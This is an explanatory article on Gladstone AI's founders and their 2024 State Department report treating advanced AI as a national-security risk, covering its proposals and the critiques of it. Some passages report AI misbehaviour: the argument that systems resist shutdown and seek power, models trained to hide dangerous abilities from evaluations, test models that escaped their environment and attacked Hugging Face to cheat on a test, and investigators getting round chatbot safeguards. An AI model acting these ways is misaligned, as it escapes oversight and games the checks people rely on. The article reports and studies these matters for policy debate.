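# Jérémie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI and their case for treating AI risk as a national-security threat

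## How the Harris brothers moved from startups to advising US security agencies

Jérémie and Edouard Harris are brothers who run Gladstone AI, a small company that briefs and advises US government agencies on advanced AI. Jérémie is its chief executive and Edouard its chief technology officer. They became widely known in March 2024, when they and Mark Beall, a former Defense Department official, published an action plan written for the US State Department. *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) compared the danger from advanced AI to that from weapons of mass destruction (WMD) and proposed licensing, limits on computing power and restrictions on published models. A year later, the brothers published a second report, on how the US government might build a superintelligence (an AI significantly more capable than humans at all tasks) without China stealing or sabotaging it.

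The report drew much of its attention because of who wrote it and who commissioned it. Warnings that AI could end in human extinction were common by 2024, but few were written under a State Department contract, and few came from startup founders whose proposals would upend the industry they had come from. TIME broke the story in *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, and the headline also included the words "government-commissioned". How much weight those words deserve depends on how the commission came about.

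Both reports use a few technical terms. Engineers train an AI model by running huge amounts of data through it and adjusting the numbers inside it, called model weights, until its outputs improve. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run or alter the model. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend. Harris and colleagues define a frontier AI lab as an organisation that builds the most capable general-purpose systems and whose research aims at artificial general intelligence (AGI) or could plausibly lead to it. They name OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. By AGI they mean a system that can outperform humans across all economically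 and strategically relevant domains. This is stricter than the definition in TIME's article, which describes AGI as a technology that could do most tasks at or above the level of a human.

### Physics, SharpestMinds and GPT-3

Jérémie started out as a physicist. According to *Jeremie Harris*, his entry in the executive-course catalogue Coursalytics, he took a bachelor's degree in physics at the University of Ottawa and a master's in biological physics at the University of Toronto. He then began a doctorate on the foundations of quantum mechanics at a centre in Ottawa linked to Germany's Max Planck institutes, but left to found a startup. According to his author note at Policy Options, a Canadian public-policy magazine, he was also a Vanier Scholar, one of Canada's main awards for doctoral students.

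The startup was SharpestMinds, which matched aspiring data scientists with engineers in the field who mentored them. Mentees paid nothing until they found a job, then paid their mentor a percentage of their first year's salary, according to an investors' database entry, Altss' *SharpestMinds*. The mentors came from companies such as Apple, Tesla and Amazon. Jérémie dates the founding to 2016. The company went through Y Combinator, the Silicon Valley programme that funds and coaches startups, in its winter 2018 batch, and another company has since acquired it. A startup directory's entry, *SharpestMinds*, lists Edouard as founder and chief executive.

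Jérémie and TIME both call SharpestMinds an AI company, which is a little generous, since it sold mentoring to people who wanted to build machine-learning systems and did not build frontier systems itself. Those years did give the brothers a place in Silicon Valley, which they use as a credential. Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, was head of Y Combinator when they went through it. Jérémie told TIME that he and his brother love the motto of moving fast and breaking things and "grew up with that philosophy", but that it stops applying once the possible damage is large enough. One outcome he fears is a catastrophe that shuts down AI research for everybody, so that nobody gets the benefits.

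Jérémie also began explaining the field to the public. He hosted the podcast of Towards Data Science, a Medium publication with over 20 million monthly views, according to his Penguin Random House biography, *Jeremie Harris*. The podcast's last episode was about the future of AI and its risks. His Vancouver Writers Fest biography, *Jeremie Harris*, lists him as a host of the news podcast Last Week in AI.

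The brothers turned to security in 2020, the year OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model much larger and much more capable than its predecessors but similar in basic design. In GZERO Media's interview *Avoiding extinction*, Jérémie said he and his brother thought the principle behind GPT-3 might extend far enough to bring "a radical acceleration in AI capabilities". The reasoning is roughly that if more computing power and data reliably produce a more capable model, then progress depends largely on money and chips, companies will race to buy chips, and governments will eventually notice that the result matters for national security. Harris and Harris (2025) write in *America’s Superintelligence Project* that they took up AI as a national-security problem on the basis of their technical training and talks with "the right friends at OpenAI", and that they already expected companies across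 the industry to race each other to build AI infrastructure.

Both versions of this story come from the brothers, who told them after OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, released in November 2022, had made their forecast look good. But TIME reports that they were briefing US officials on AI risk in 2021, so their claim to have been early does not depend only on their memory.

### Gladstone AI and Mark Beall

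The brothers founded Gladstone AI with Beall in 2021, according to GZERO Media, though other accounts give 2022. They had friends in the labs, and Beall had Pentagon experience from working in the office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, on subjects from the Middle East to counterterrorism, and then as a special assistant to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's top military officer. He later led strategy and policy at the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the Pentagon office then trying to spread AI across the armed forces. These details come from ACT-IAC's *Mark Beall*, a biography on the site of a government-and-industry technology council. Thunderbird School of Global Management's *Mark Beall*, a business school faculty page, adds a period at Amazon Web Services and describes him as Gladstone's chief executive, a post Jérémie held by March 2024.

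Gladstone had four people at the time of the State Department report. It mainly gave technical briefings to government employees, and Jérémie says the audiences ranged from cabinet secretaries to working-level officers. It also taught courses, including an executive certificate in the foundations of AI offered with Arizona State University's Thunderbird School of Global Management (2023). The school described the teaching as "no-math, no-code" and listed national security among the reasons to enrol. The firm also wrote policy and risk reports for security agencies and offered software. A vendor directory's entry, *Gladstone AI*, describes a web application that used OpenAI's GPT-4 to search and summarise procurement contracts for government buyers. The firm called it "AI Observatory". Harris and colleagues later proposed that the government create an office of the same name to monitor developments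 in advanced AI.

### The State Department commission

The brothers first had to find someone in government whose job was to deal with AI risk. They told TIME that officials at many of their earliest briefings agreed the risks were significant but said another team or department was responsible. Late in 2021 they reached the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation. Teams there have a mandate to work across agencies on risks from emerging technologies, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, so they had less reason to send the brothers elsewhere. Luck seems to have played a part, as Jérémie told GZERO Media that they "happened upon" the team.

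Jérémie and Beall briefed the bureau, and in October 2022 it put out a tender for a report that could help it decide whether to add AI to the list of risks it monitors. Gladstone won the contract, which was worth $250,000 according to public records that TIME consulted.

The bureau acted a month before ChatGPT's release, which counts in its favour because its officials were not reacting to the alarm that followed. However, it paid the same people who had persuaded it that the question deserved a study to write that study, so the contract is not an outside check on Gladstone's thesis. This arrangement is common in government contracting, since the firm that raises a problem often knows it best.

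In an undated notice, reproduced in Granted AI's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research and Development (R&D) Safety and Security*, the bureau requested a comprehensive assessment of the proliferation and security risks of advanced AI, particularly during research and development. It asked applicants to cover both accidental and deliberate harm, and specifically mentioned misalignment. The notice is not identified as the October 2022 tender, but Gladstone's report closely matches the request.

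Nonproliferation officials try to keep dangerous materials and know-how from people who would use them. In spring 2024, the U.S. Department of State's funding notice *Increasing Cyber and Physical Security of Global Artificial Intelligence Research and Development* described two ways AI can make that work harder. A widely available model can spread technical information about weapons of mass destruction, and AI systems or the expertise behind them can leak to someone who wants such weapons. Model weights are in this respect a little like enriched uranium, costly to produce and dangerous in the wrong hands, except that a thief can copy them and leave the original in place. The department offered $2 million for projects to protect AI developers against theft and leaks, including a trial at a developer outside the United States.

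The client's line of work seems to have shaped the plan. Harris and colleagues proposed export controls, an international agency to verify compliance and a regime among allies to control the supply chain, all of which have counterparts in the control of nuclear and chemical weapons. These tools suit what they call weaponization risk, the risk that people use AI to carry out catastrophic attacks. They are less suited to loss of control, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend and nobody can stop it, because this could happen inside a well-guarded lab from which no one has stolen anything. Harris and colleagues respond that the spread of AI capabilities makes both risks worse, because more developers then hold dangerous systems.

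The work took thirteen months and drew on conversations with more than two hundred people in government, industry and research. Before the final plan, it produced at least one other document, a 2023 survey of AI technologies that the plan cites as "Deliverable 2". Jérémie says that Gladstone held workshops at which weapons experts from across the government attacked the analysis and recommendations to find their weak points. The firm delivered the 247-page plan on 26 February 2024 and published it two weeks later.

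One State Department bureau commissioned and paid for the report, but that does not mean that the government agreed with it. According to a disclaimer on the first page, the authors are responsible for the contents, and their views "do not reflect the views of the United States Department of State", or of the US government. The department did not respond when TIME asked for comment on the report or asked whether the bureau had decided to add AI to its list. Much of the plan was beyond the bureau's power anyway. Creating the licensing agency that the authors wanted, for example, would require an act of Congress.

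The State Department has continued to fund work on AI and weapons. In June 2026 the fund behind the 2024 notice, by then part of a Bureau of Arms Control and Nonproliferation, issued *Mitigating Proliferation Risks Posed by Artificial Intelligence Enabled Molecular Models*, which invited proposals for safeguards against the misuse of AI models of molecules. The department thus still treats AI as a proliferation risk, though it is unclear whether Gladstone's report contributed to this.

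Harris and colleagues urged the government to prepare for AI incidents by, among other things, giving officials more education and training, which Gladstone sells. TIME noted the overlap. It is a fair reason to discount that recommendation, though Beall had been making the same case before the firm existed, when he led the design of the Defense Department's AI education strategy. The proposals that drew the most attention, such as a legal limit on training compute, would not obviously have brought Gladstone any business.

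### After the report

Beall had left Gladstone by the time the plan was published, and that same day he launched Americans for AI Safety, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates). The group told TIME that it wanted to make AI safety a key issue in the 2024 elections and see legislation passed by the end of that year. It said it hoped to raise millions of dollars but did not disclose its total so far. Beall left to work full-time on policy advocacy, according to a note on *Mark Beall on AI and US National Security* (2024), a podcast episode he recorded while still at Gladstone.

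Beall has stayed in that line of work. He handles relations with Congress and the executive branch for the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, according to a biography from the Federation of American Scientists, a science-policy organisation (*Mark Beall, Jr*). He has also testified before Congress on AI and national security, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (*Mark Beall*). His views have remained close to those of his former partners and in places go further. In a 2025 talk, *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, he argued that AGI is a greater challenge than nuclear weapons or great-power competition, and that the US might have only three years to get ready. He grouped his proposals under "protect" (export controls and deterrence), "promote" (military adoption of AI) and "prepare" (openness between companies and government, and diplomacy towards China). He was willing to consider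 nationalising the labs if nothing else worked. He thought the cultural gap between Silicon Valley and Washington was a worse threat than any foreign adversary.

The brothers kept the firm and continued to work for the government, on more ordinary problems as well as catastrophic risks. In June 2025, two months after their superintelligence report, the Air Force gave Gladstone a three-year contract to modernise flight testing with AI. Gladstone was the only bidder in an open competition, according to *FA930125D0005* on the contract database HigherGov. Orders under the contract can total just under $5 million. *Air Force Award*, on a second database, Federal Compass, shows that the latest order was in January 2026 and that $720,000 has been committed so far, nearly three times what the State Department paid for the report that made the firm well known.

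## What the 2024 report said about the danger, and how strong its evidence was

Harris and colleagues open by arguing that rapid progress in AI is creating "entirely new categories" of catastrophic risk, which they call "WMD-like" and "WMD-enabling". Roughly, an AI system poses a WMD-like risk if it could itself do as much damage as a nuclear or biological weapon, for example by crippling a country's infrastructure. It poses a WMD-enabling risk if it could help someone build or use an existing type of weapon of mass destruction. Their definition of catastrophic covers events up to and including human extinction, so a reader can accept the claim for less severe events but reject it for extinction.

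### The two risks

Weaponization is the easier risk to picture. Gladstone expects advanced systems to help people design and even carry out biological, chemical and cyber attacks, and to make new military uses of robot swarms possible. In a related document, it imagines someone typing a one-sentence request for an untraceable attack on the North American power grid and getting an answer good enough to succeed. Egan's CNN article, *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene*, includes this example along with massive disinformation campaigns and psychological manipulation. In 2024, anyone could already use AI to write propaganda, but no public system came near to taking down a grid on request.

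The argument about loss of control is longer. Developers train a system to pursue a goal, but current techniques cannot ensure that it is the goal they intended. The system cannot achieve any goal once it is switched off, so a capable enough system has a reason to prevent that. It has similar reasons to acquire money, computing power or influence, which help with almost any goal. If it also plans better than people do, it may succeed. The authors conclude, in a passage TIME quoted, that such systems "could behave adversarially to human beings by default", meaning without anyone building hostility into them. They cite *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, a 2019 mathematical paper by Turner and colleagues. It supports the claim that systems have reasons to avoid shutdown and gain power, but only for idealised agents that maximise a reward perfectly, and nobody knows how closely a trained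 model resembles one.

The authors acknowledge that there is no direct empirical evidence that a future AGI would behave dangerously, and none that it would behave safely, according to Krietzberg's *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report*, an article for the news site TheStreet. They rely on theory and on experiments with weaker systems, an approach they say has "significant limitations". So in 2024 the case for weaponization risk was stronger than the case for loss of control, because it extrapolated from attacks that people already carry out, while loss of control depended on a kind of system that did not exist.

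Competition between labs makes both risks worse. The first company to reach AGI could expect most of the economic rewards, so each lab has an immediate reason to build bigger systems and much less reason to spend money on safety or security that brings in no revenue. When GZERO Media asked Jérémie what had alarmed him most, he said labs were under pressure to accelerate and were increasingly hiring people more interested in capabilities than in risks. He also saw an opportunity for government safeguards, because many executives and staff wanted a more balanced approach and might welcome them.

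The danger could then spread beyond the labs if a foreign government stole a model's weights or a developer published them. Anyone with the weights could strip out the safeguards, which was already easy and cheap in 2024, and nobody could recall the copies.

### What the security framing adds

Most of these arguments were familiar to people who worked on AI safety, but Harris and colleagues restated them for people who work on weapons. If AI is treated as a proliferation problem, an existing office is responsible for it, as the brothers had learned when they looked for one. The government can also use established methods, and Harris and colleagues wanted it to have two of them for AI. The first is an indications-and-warnings framework, in which intelligence analysts agree beforehand on the observable signs that a crisis is coming, so that they don't have to argue about what the signs mean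 when they appear. The second is a scenario-based contingency plan, in which officials work out who would do what if a particular incident happened.

Security planners are also used to spending money on threats that may never materialise. The authors admit that the timescale and degree of risk are highly uncertain, and argue that this uncertainty, together with how severe and irreversible the worst cases are, calls for a wide margin of safety. Unlike scientists, who can reasonably wait for better evidence, planners have to act before a catastrophe is proven, because by then it would be too late to prevent it. But the same reasoning would justify precautions against any sufficiently terrible danger, however thin the evidence, so planners also have to consider how likely the danger is. According to Egan, the authors also warn that regulation could prove harmful if AI develops more slowly than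 expected.

In a long review of the report, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, pointed to another drawback. He thought most national-security officials can only take in specific, tangible scenarios, and that many can only take in scenarios with a human enemy. Anyone who briefs them therefore has to stress rival states and terrorists, although he thought most of the danger comes from the AI systems themselves and is harder to specify. He did not think this was fatal, because the scenarios with human enemies are real and justify many of the right measures anyway.

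He was more critical of the report for considering loss of control only through a failure of alignment, because people could also lose control of systems that do what their owners want. A company that lets AI make its decisions may outcompete one that keeps people in charge, and its rivals then have to follow. People could hand over most important decisions this way, each time for sensible local reasons. Some people would also deliberately set an AI to pursue money or power. Most of this would not look like an attack, so an office watching for attacks would probably miss it.

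### The interviews

The report's own evidence came from conversations with more than two hundred people, including officials from the US, British and Canadian governments, staff of cloud-computing companies and AI safety organisations, and employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. Jérémie told GZERO Media that the team already knew who the most important people in the field were and had talked with many of them before. The team tried to reach every group with an informed opinion, including executives, researchers who build capabilities and people sceptical of AI risk. The conversations are useful for learning what insiders think is going wrong, but they are poor evidence of how many insiders think so, because the team chose whom to talk to and gave no breakdown of the answers.

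TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* gives several examples of lab employees' concerns, all without names or employers. One person worried that their lab had a lax approach to safety because it did not want to slow down. Another said that their lab expected AGI soon but lacked the means to contain it. The report also says that many of the labs' own technical staff privately judged security "inadequate to resist a sustained IP exfiltration campaign by a sophisticated attacker", which means that a capable state could probably copy the models. It adds that thieves may already have succeeded, but this was a guess. Mowshowitz found it odd that no stolen model had turned up anywhere if security was so poor, and supposed that nobody had yet tried very hard.

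The report's most solid finding is that safety tests, which labs call evaluations, can show that a model is able to do something dangerous but can't show that it is unable to. When a model fails such a test, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found the way to bring it out. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) likewise argues that tests can establish a lower bound on what a model can do, and adds that the risk of misalignment may prove intractable to evaluate. Harris and colleagues also argue that developers have an incentive to game the tests. A developer who knows the questions in advance can train a model to pass, and teaching a model to hide a dangerous behaviour is easier than removing it. They cite an expert with "direct knowledge" of one lab who believed it was doing this. That accusation rests on one anonymous person, but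 anyone can check the reasoning about what tests can prove.

The evidence for the report's numbers is much weaker. Gladstone asked technical sources at frontier labs to estimate the chance that an AI incident would have "global and irreversible effects" during 2024, and the answers ranged from 4% to 20%. Gladstone calls the estimates informal and probably biased. According to Krietzberg, one of the brothers later wrote on X that they had asked only five to ten people, and that those working on the most advanced systems always gave the higher figures. Mowshowitz noted that the question was vague enough for an election result to count. No obvious catastrophe occurred that year, which hardly supports the estimates but does not refute even the 20% figure.

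### How the press told it

TIME obtained the report before publication and led its exclusive with the phrase "extinction-level threat to the human species", which the report uses to describe the worst case. Egan's CNN headline also used the phrase, qualified with "could". A shorter headline for TIME's story, "AI Poses Extinction-Level Risk, State-Funded Report Says", omits that this is the worst case. *Government Commissioned Report* (2024), in the insurance trade publication Claims Journal, said that AI was creating new categories of weapons of mass destruction, without the "-like" on which the original claim depends. Fox Business' headline, *US-funded report issues urgent AI warning of 'uncontrollable' systems turning on humans*, featured the more speculative of the two risks.

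"Government-commissioned", "State-funded" and "US-funded" are all accurate, but someone who read only the headlines could easily take Gladstone's opinions for the State Department's. In Egan's article, a department official repeated to CNN that the report did not represent the government's views. The White House spokesperson praised President Biden's executive order on AI and called on Congress to pass legislation, but neither endorsed nor disputed Gladstone's findings.

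### Critics and replies

Mowshowitz already believed most of the report's claims about the danger, but thought it would not convince an informed sceptic. Its account of how unprepared the labs are relies on three people. The authors had about two hundred to choose from, so a sceptic can assume that these three were the most worried and were describing their biggest fears. Mowshowitz wanted to know what percentage of those asked thought their lab was unprepared. He saw more value in the report for people new to the subject, who might feel free to take the standard arguments seriously because the document was government-backed.

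Other critics rejected the premise. Krietzberg reports that a number of experts objected on X to building a policy around AGI, which did not exist and which many researchers doubt is possible. He also quotes two established sceptics, who were speaking about extinction warnings in general. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had advised the White House on technology, said that there is "no science in X risk" (existential risk) and that policy should address the concrete harms AI already does. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist formerly at Google, complained that the same people promote both AI utopia and AI doom, funded by the billionaires who build the systems.

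David Bader, who directs the Institute for Data Science at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, discussed the report itself with Krietzberg. He saw "a lot of hype" but also real threats. He thought AGI was a long way off and wanted people to keep other harms in view, such as algorithmic bias and deepfakes. Even so, he liked much of the plan, especially securing the AI supply chain. His position is coherent, because poor security at the labs is a problem however far off AGI is.

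The report anticipates some of these objections. It names Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher, as experts who rate existential risk very low, and answers that many other leading researchers disagree. This shows that the concern is respectable, but counting famous names on each side can't settle the question. The report also answers the complaint that catastrophic risks distract from present harms, saying that the government can and should work on both.

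The brothers also defended the evidence in interviews. Jérémie told CNN that a growing body of research, some of it published at leading AI conferences, suggested that AI could become uncontrollable above a certain level of capability. He told TIME that many of the employees had considered going public but expected to lose their influence over key decisions if they did. He also said that the people who followed the risks most closely were often the most worried. Edouard answered the argument that nothing terrible had happened yet by comparing AI development to Russian roulette, where surviving one pull of the trigger is no reason to pull it again. The comparison assumes that AI development could end in catastrophe, which sceptics dispute. But he is right that developers cannot infer much about a far more capable system from the good behaviour of a weaker one.

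The authors also replied to Mowshowitz's review. They thanked him and corrected him on the compute thresholds, but did not address his complaint about the evidence.

### The evidence in 2026

Gladstone's sources stayed anonymous in 2024, but in July 2026 many lab employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which raises similar concerns. It warns of a real risk that AI development will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the systems, and says that companies and countries are under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. At one count it had 1,171 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The total later passed 1,300, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic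 researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*.

After this letter, a sceptic can no longer attribute the worry to three unhappy people. The authors' account of the race also looks stronger now that people running the labs describe it in much the same way. However, the signatories selected themselves, so the letter does not provide the percentage Mowshowitz asked for. It also does not accuse any lab of lax safety.

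Some employees did go that far. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that neither it nor OpenAI, where he had worked before, was acting responsibly. Nolan reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him about how seriously the company's staff take the danger. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees are more concerned. Jérémie had said something similar two years earlier. These statements are good evidence of what informed people believe, though those people could still be wrong. Gebru's suspicion that talk of doom is a sales pitch is hard to apply to Coxon, since he resigned over the danger.

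In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken out of their test environment and attacked a real company, Hugging Face, to get information that would help them cheat on the test. Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the immediate damage was limited and that observers called it the first real-world case of loss of control. The incident bears out the employee who had worried about containment. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who once worked for OpenAI as a contractor, told Booth that the environment had never been truly sealed.

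The incident only partly supports the theory of power-seeking AI. The models broke into other systems as a means to an end, as the theory predicts, and nobody had told them to. But they did it to get a better score on one test, and there is no sign that they tried to gain lasting power.

The best new evidence on misuse comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. In spring 2026 its investigators tried to get attack plans out of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The safeguards on all four platforms responded, but the investigators got around them with common techniques, and each platform then produced a plan the investigators judged feasible in under twelve hours. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* says the information was not new, but the platforms assembled it in hours instead of weeks or months. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable'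 attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) adds that the investigators tested each platform only once, and that the companies say they have since improved their safeguards. These results support a modest version of the weaponization argument, in which AI saves an attacker time and research. The plans were for conventional attacks, so they do not show whether the same systems could help anyone build a weapon of mass destruction.

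## What the 2024 report proposed, and the objections to it

Harris and colleagues divide their plan into five groups of measures, which they call lines of effort. Three would build one set of rules in stages. The president would impose temporary safeguards, Congress would make them permanent, and diplomats would extend them to other countries. The other two, preparedness and safety research, would give the government the staff and knowledge to administer the rules.

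### From interim safeguards to a treaty

The interim safeguards would cover the first one to three years. The report argued that the president should act first because AI was moving too fast for the ordinary policy process. An AI Observatory would track frontier AI development, a task force would coordinate the agencies, and developers would have to follow temporary safety and security rules. The government would also control exports of advanced chips and other parts of the AI supply chain. It was unclear whether the president had the power to do all this. The report listed four laws that might provide it, including the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence, but acknowledged that these might not apply. In that case, it proposed calling on the labs to comply voluntarily.

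The government would use the time gained to train officials, agree on warning signs and write contingency plans. It would also fund technical standards and safety research, including research on alignment methods that might still work on AGI.

Congress would then create the Frontier AI Systems Administration (FAISA), which would write rules for the most powerful models and license their development and deployment. Developers would owe a legal duty of care covering accidental harm and the protection of their models' weights. The worst violations would be crimes. TIME reports that these might include publishing the weights of a powerful model, which could carry a jail sentence. In an emergency, the government could suspend licences, order precautions or even halt work across the industry. Companies could sue for their losses if an emergency order later proved unjustified.

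Finally, the US would try to write the same safeguards into international law. An International AI Agency would verify that countries complied, and the US and its allies would jointly control the supply chain. The report said that regulating the spread of high-end chips might be the most important requirement. One idea was to make export licences depend on technology on the chip that could reveal its use in a large training run.

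The report's title, "Defense in Depth", is a security planners' term for using several overlapping controls so that no single failure is fatal. For example, a thief who copied a lab's best model would still need chips to run it at scale, and export controls might prevent the thief from getting them. If those controls failed, officials would still have a contingency plan. This approach works best when the controls fail for different reasons. But licensing, export controls and chip monitoring all depend on dangerous models needing an enormous amount of computing power to train, and if that stops being true, all three will become weaker.

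### How much computing power to allow

Nobody can know before training exactly what a model will be able to do, but a regulator can count chips and estimate training compute, so the report uses compute as a rough stand-in for danger. It bases the limits on the "AI breakout timeline", the time an actor would need to train, from scratch, a system equal to the current state of the art. Arms-control specialists use "breakout" similarly, for the time a country would need to make enough material for a nuclear bomb. Contingency planners would say how much warning they needed, and the regulator would set the limits to match. The report's example aims for a breakout timeline of 18 months for an equivalent of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, under worst-case assumptions.

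A rough calculation, which is not Gladstone's, shows what such a target involves. The research group Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Doing that in 18 months, or about 47 million seconds, would require about 4.4 × 10^17 operations a second. Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for large training runs in 2024, can perform about 10^15 a second, and a training run might use 40% of that. About 1,100 H100s would therefore be enough, so a regulator who wanted 18 months' warning would have to keep unlicensed actors below that number. Meta planned to have 350,000 H100s by the end of 2024.

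If better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with a tenth of the compute, the same 1,100 chips would do it in under two months. To make training take 18 months again, the regulator would have to lower the limit to about 110 chips, which fit in fourteen ordinary AI servers and would be very hard to detect.

In a passage that TIME quotes, the report concedes that better algorithms could "ultimately" make it "impractical" to contain advanced AI by controlling compute. It suggests that the new agency consider blocking the publication of research that makes algorithms more efficient, but admits that this might harm the US industry and prove unfeasible. A legal limit on compute would also give developers a strong reason to look for more efficient algorithms. In March 2025 OpenAI told the US government that the cost of using a given level of AI capability falls about tenfold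 every year. That is the cost of running models, not training them, so breakout timelines may shrink more slowly. Still, compute limits look like a way to gain some years, and the plan depends on the government using those years well.

### The example tiers

The report's example of a licensing system, as described in Mowshowitz's review, has four tiers, divided at 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. Developers would have to test second-tier models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and a score of 70% would move a model into the third tier. According to the report, a leak of a third-tier model's weights could create a significant and irreversible national-security risk, and fourth-tier models were too dangerous to develop for now because of the risk of loss of control. By Epoch's estimate, GPT-4 belongs in the fourth tier, although it had already been on the market for a year.

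TIME reports instead that the example cap was "just above" the compute used for GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. But a cap of 10^25 would be only about half of Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. OpenAI has never published the figure, so the accounts may differ because they rely on different guesses about it. A cap just above GPT-4 would have limited new models to about the compute of the most advanced existing ones, while a cap below it would have outlawed training models that companies were already selling.

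The authors replied to Mowshowitz that all the numbers were illustrations of how a regulator could calculate consistent thresholds, and that they had made this clear in several places in the report. They wrote that any specific number would soon be out of date, which was also why they wanted the agency to have broad freedom to set its own. They cited TIME's sentence as correctly describing the cap as an example, but they did not say where GPT-4 would fall.

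Mowshowitz accepted the correction and regretted missing the point. But he replied that people would treat the numbers as proposals anyway, so an author should choose examples he would want to adopt. He is probably right, because readers can't judge how strict a licensing system is without a number, and the only numbers available were very strict. He liked the structure and wanted to negotiate the thresholds, with rules on protecting weights starting at 10^25 or more likely 10^26 FLOP, and an outright ban no lower than 10^27.

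### Politics, competition and China

The brothers acknowledged that many people in the industry would find their recommendations overzealous. Greg Allen, who directed an AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told TIME that the US government was "extremely unlikely" to adopt a cap. Its policy was to give developers extra duties above set compute thresholds, and he did not expect that to change without "some kind of exogenous shock". Mowshowitz thought Allen was extrapolating too confidently, since a reporting threshold would have seemed just as unlikely a year or two earlier, but the government has not so far adopted a cap.

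Another common worry was that strict rules would make the US lose its lead. The report replies that its rules would leave most American AI companies alone, and that tighter security would help the US compete, because rivals could otherwise close the gap by stealing models. It accepts that some loss of competitiveness is unavoidable if companies now compete partly by ignoring the risk of a catastrophe. It also warns that overregulation could strengthen foreign chip industries and so reduce American influence over the supply chain. Mowshowitz found these answers reasonable in principle, but thought the report's example tiers would gravely harm American competitiveness and push development abroad, mostly to friendly countries such as Britain. He expected his own, higher thresholds to have little effect except on future models that might be dangerous.

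China is a harder problem for the plan. The US and its allies would control the supply of chips, and China would be asked to accept limits on what it could build with them. Mowshowitz found no explanation of what China would get in return or what would happen if it refused. Very low limits make this worse, because the US would give up the option of staying far ahead. The plan does offer some leverage, since China depended on foreign chips and might accept rules that also bound American labs. But the report lists reliable verification as an unsolved problem, and neither government would have much reason to stop at a limit if it suspected the other of exceeding it.

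Mowshowitz also faulted the report for not answering what he considered the best arguments against regulating AI: that governments usually regulate badly, and that large companies learn to turn the rules to their advantage (regulatory capture). He supported regulation anyway because he thought the alternative was worse. A compute threshold offers some protection against capture at first, since only the richest companies reach it. As chips get cheaper, smaller companies reach it too, and they find lawyers and security staff harder to afford. An agency would have to keep raising the threshold to avoid this, but better algorithms would be a reason to lower it. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* says that rules should reduce risk "without locking today's industry structure into law". This aim is sensible, though OpenAI is one of the companies that would benefit most from locking in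 that structure.

### Open weights

The Harrises expected their proposal to outlaw the publication of powerful models' weights to be unpopular. Edouard told TIME that open source was "overall massively positive for the world" and that they had spent a lot of time looking for an alternative. He argued that a model that looks safe on release may become dangerous once people find new ways to use it, and by then "all you can do is just take the damage". With a closed model, the company can restrict or withdraw it if it finds a problem. His argument fits the report's point that safety tests cannot prove a model harmless.

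Allen had some sympathy with this but pointed out that US law has limited reach, and asked whether the open-source community would move to Europe. The international line of effort is meant to prevent that, but it comes last, so a domestic ban could drive developers abroad for years before a treaty applied to them.

Ben Brooks criticised the report's tiers when it came out, and its authors said their correction about the numbers also applied to most of his commentary. His August 2025 essay for AI Frontiers, *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, argues more broadly that governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict one only if it poses an unacceptable risk that they cannot reduce at a lower cost. He says they should also weigh how confident they are in an estimate of harm, and he thinks many arguments for restriction rest on speculation. Brooks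 is a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and formerly led public policy at Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, according to AI Frontiers' *Ben Brooks*.

Brooks and Edouard mainly disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. Brooks's rule works well for harms that people can correct after they appear, but less well for a published model, because millions of people may have downloaded it before the evidence he asks for arrives. Edouard's argument could apply to any model, since any model might become dangerous some day, so it needs a threshold, and nobody has managed to justify one. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) rejects the choice between "open" and "closed" altogether. It finds that open models are rapidly catching up with closed ones, so a ban would now cover much more than it would have in 2024.

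The dispute resumed in 2026, when Anthropic proposed ways to regulate open models. Critics called the proposals regulatory capture presented as national security, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*. The article suggests considering how close a model's dangerous abilities are to the frontier, whether or not its weights are open. It adds that restrictions hinder weaker attackers but do little against anyone who can pay for a training run or steal a model. That is a fair objection to relying on a ban alone, though Gladstone also proposed security rules and chip controls to address those stronger attackers.

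### What US policy has done since

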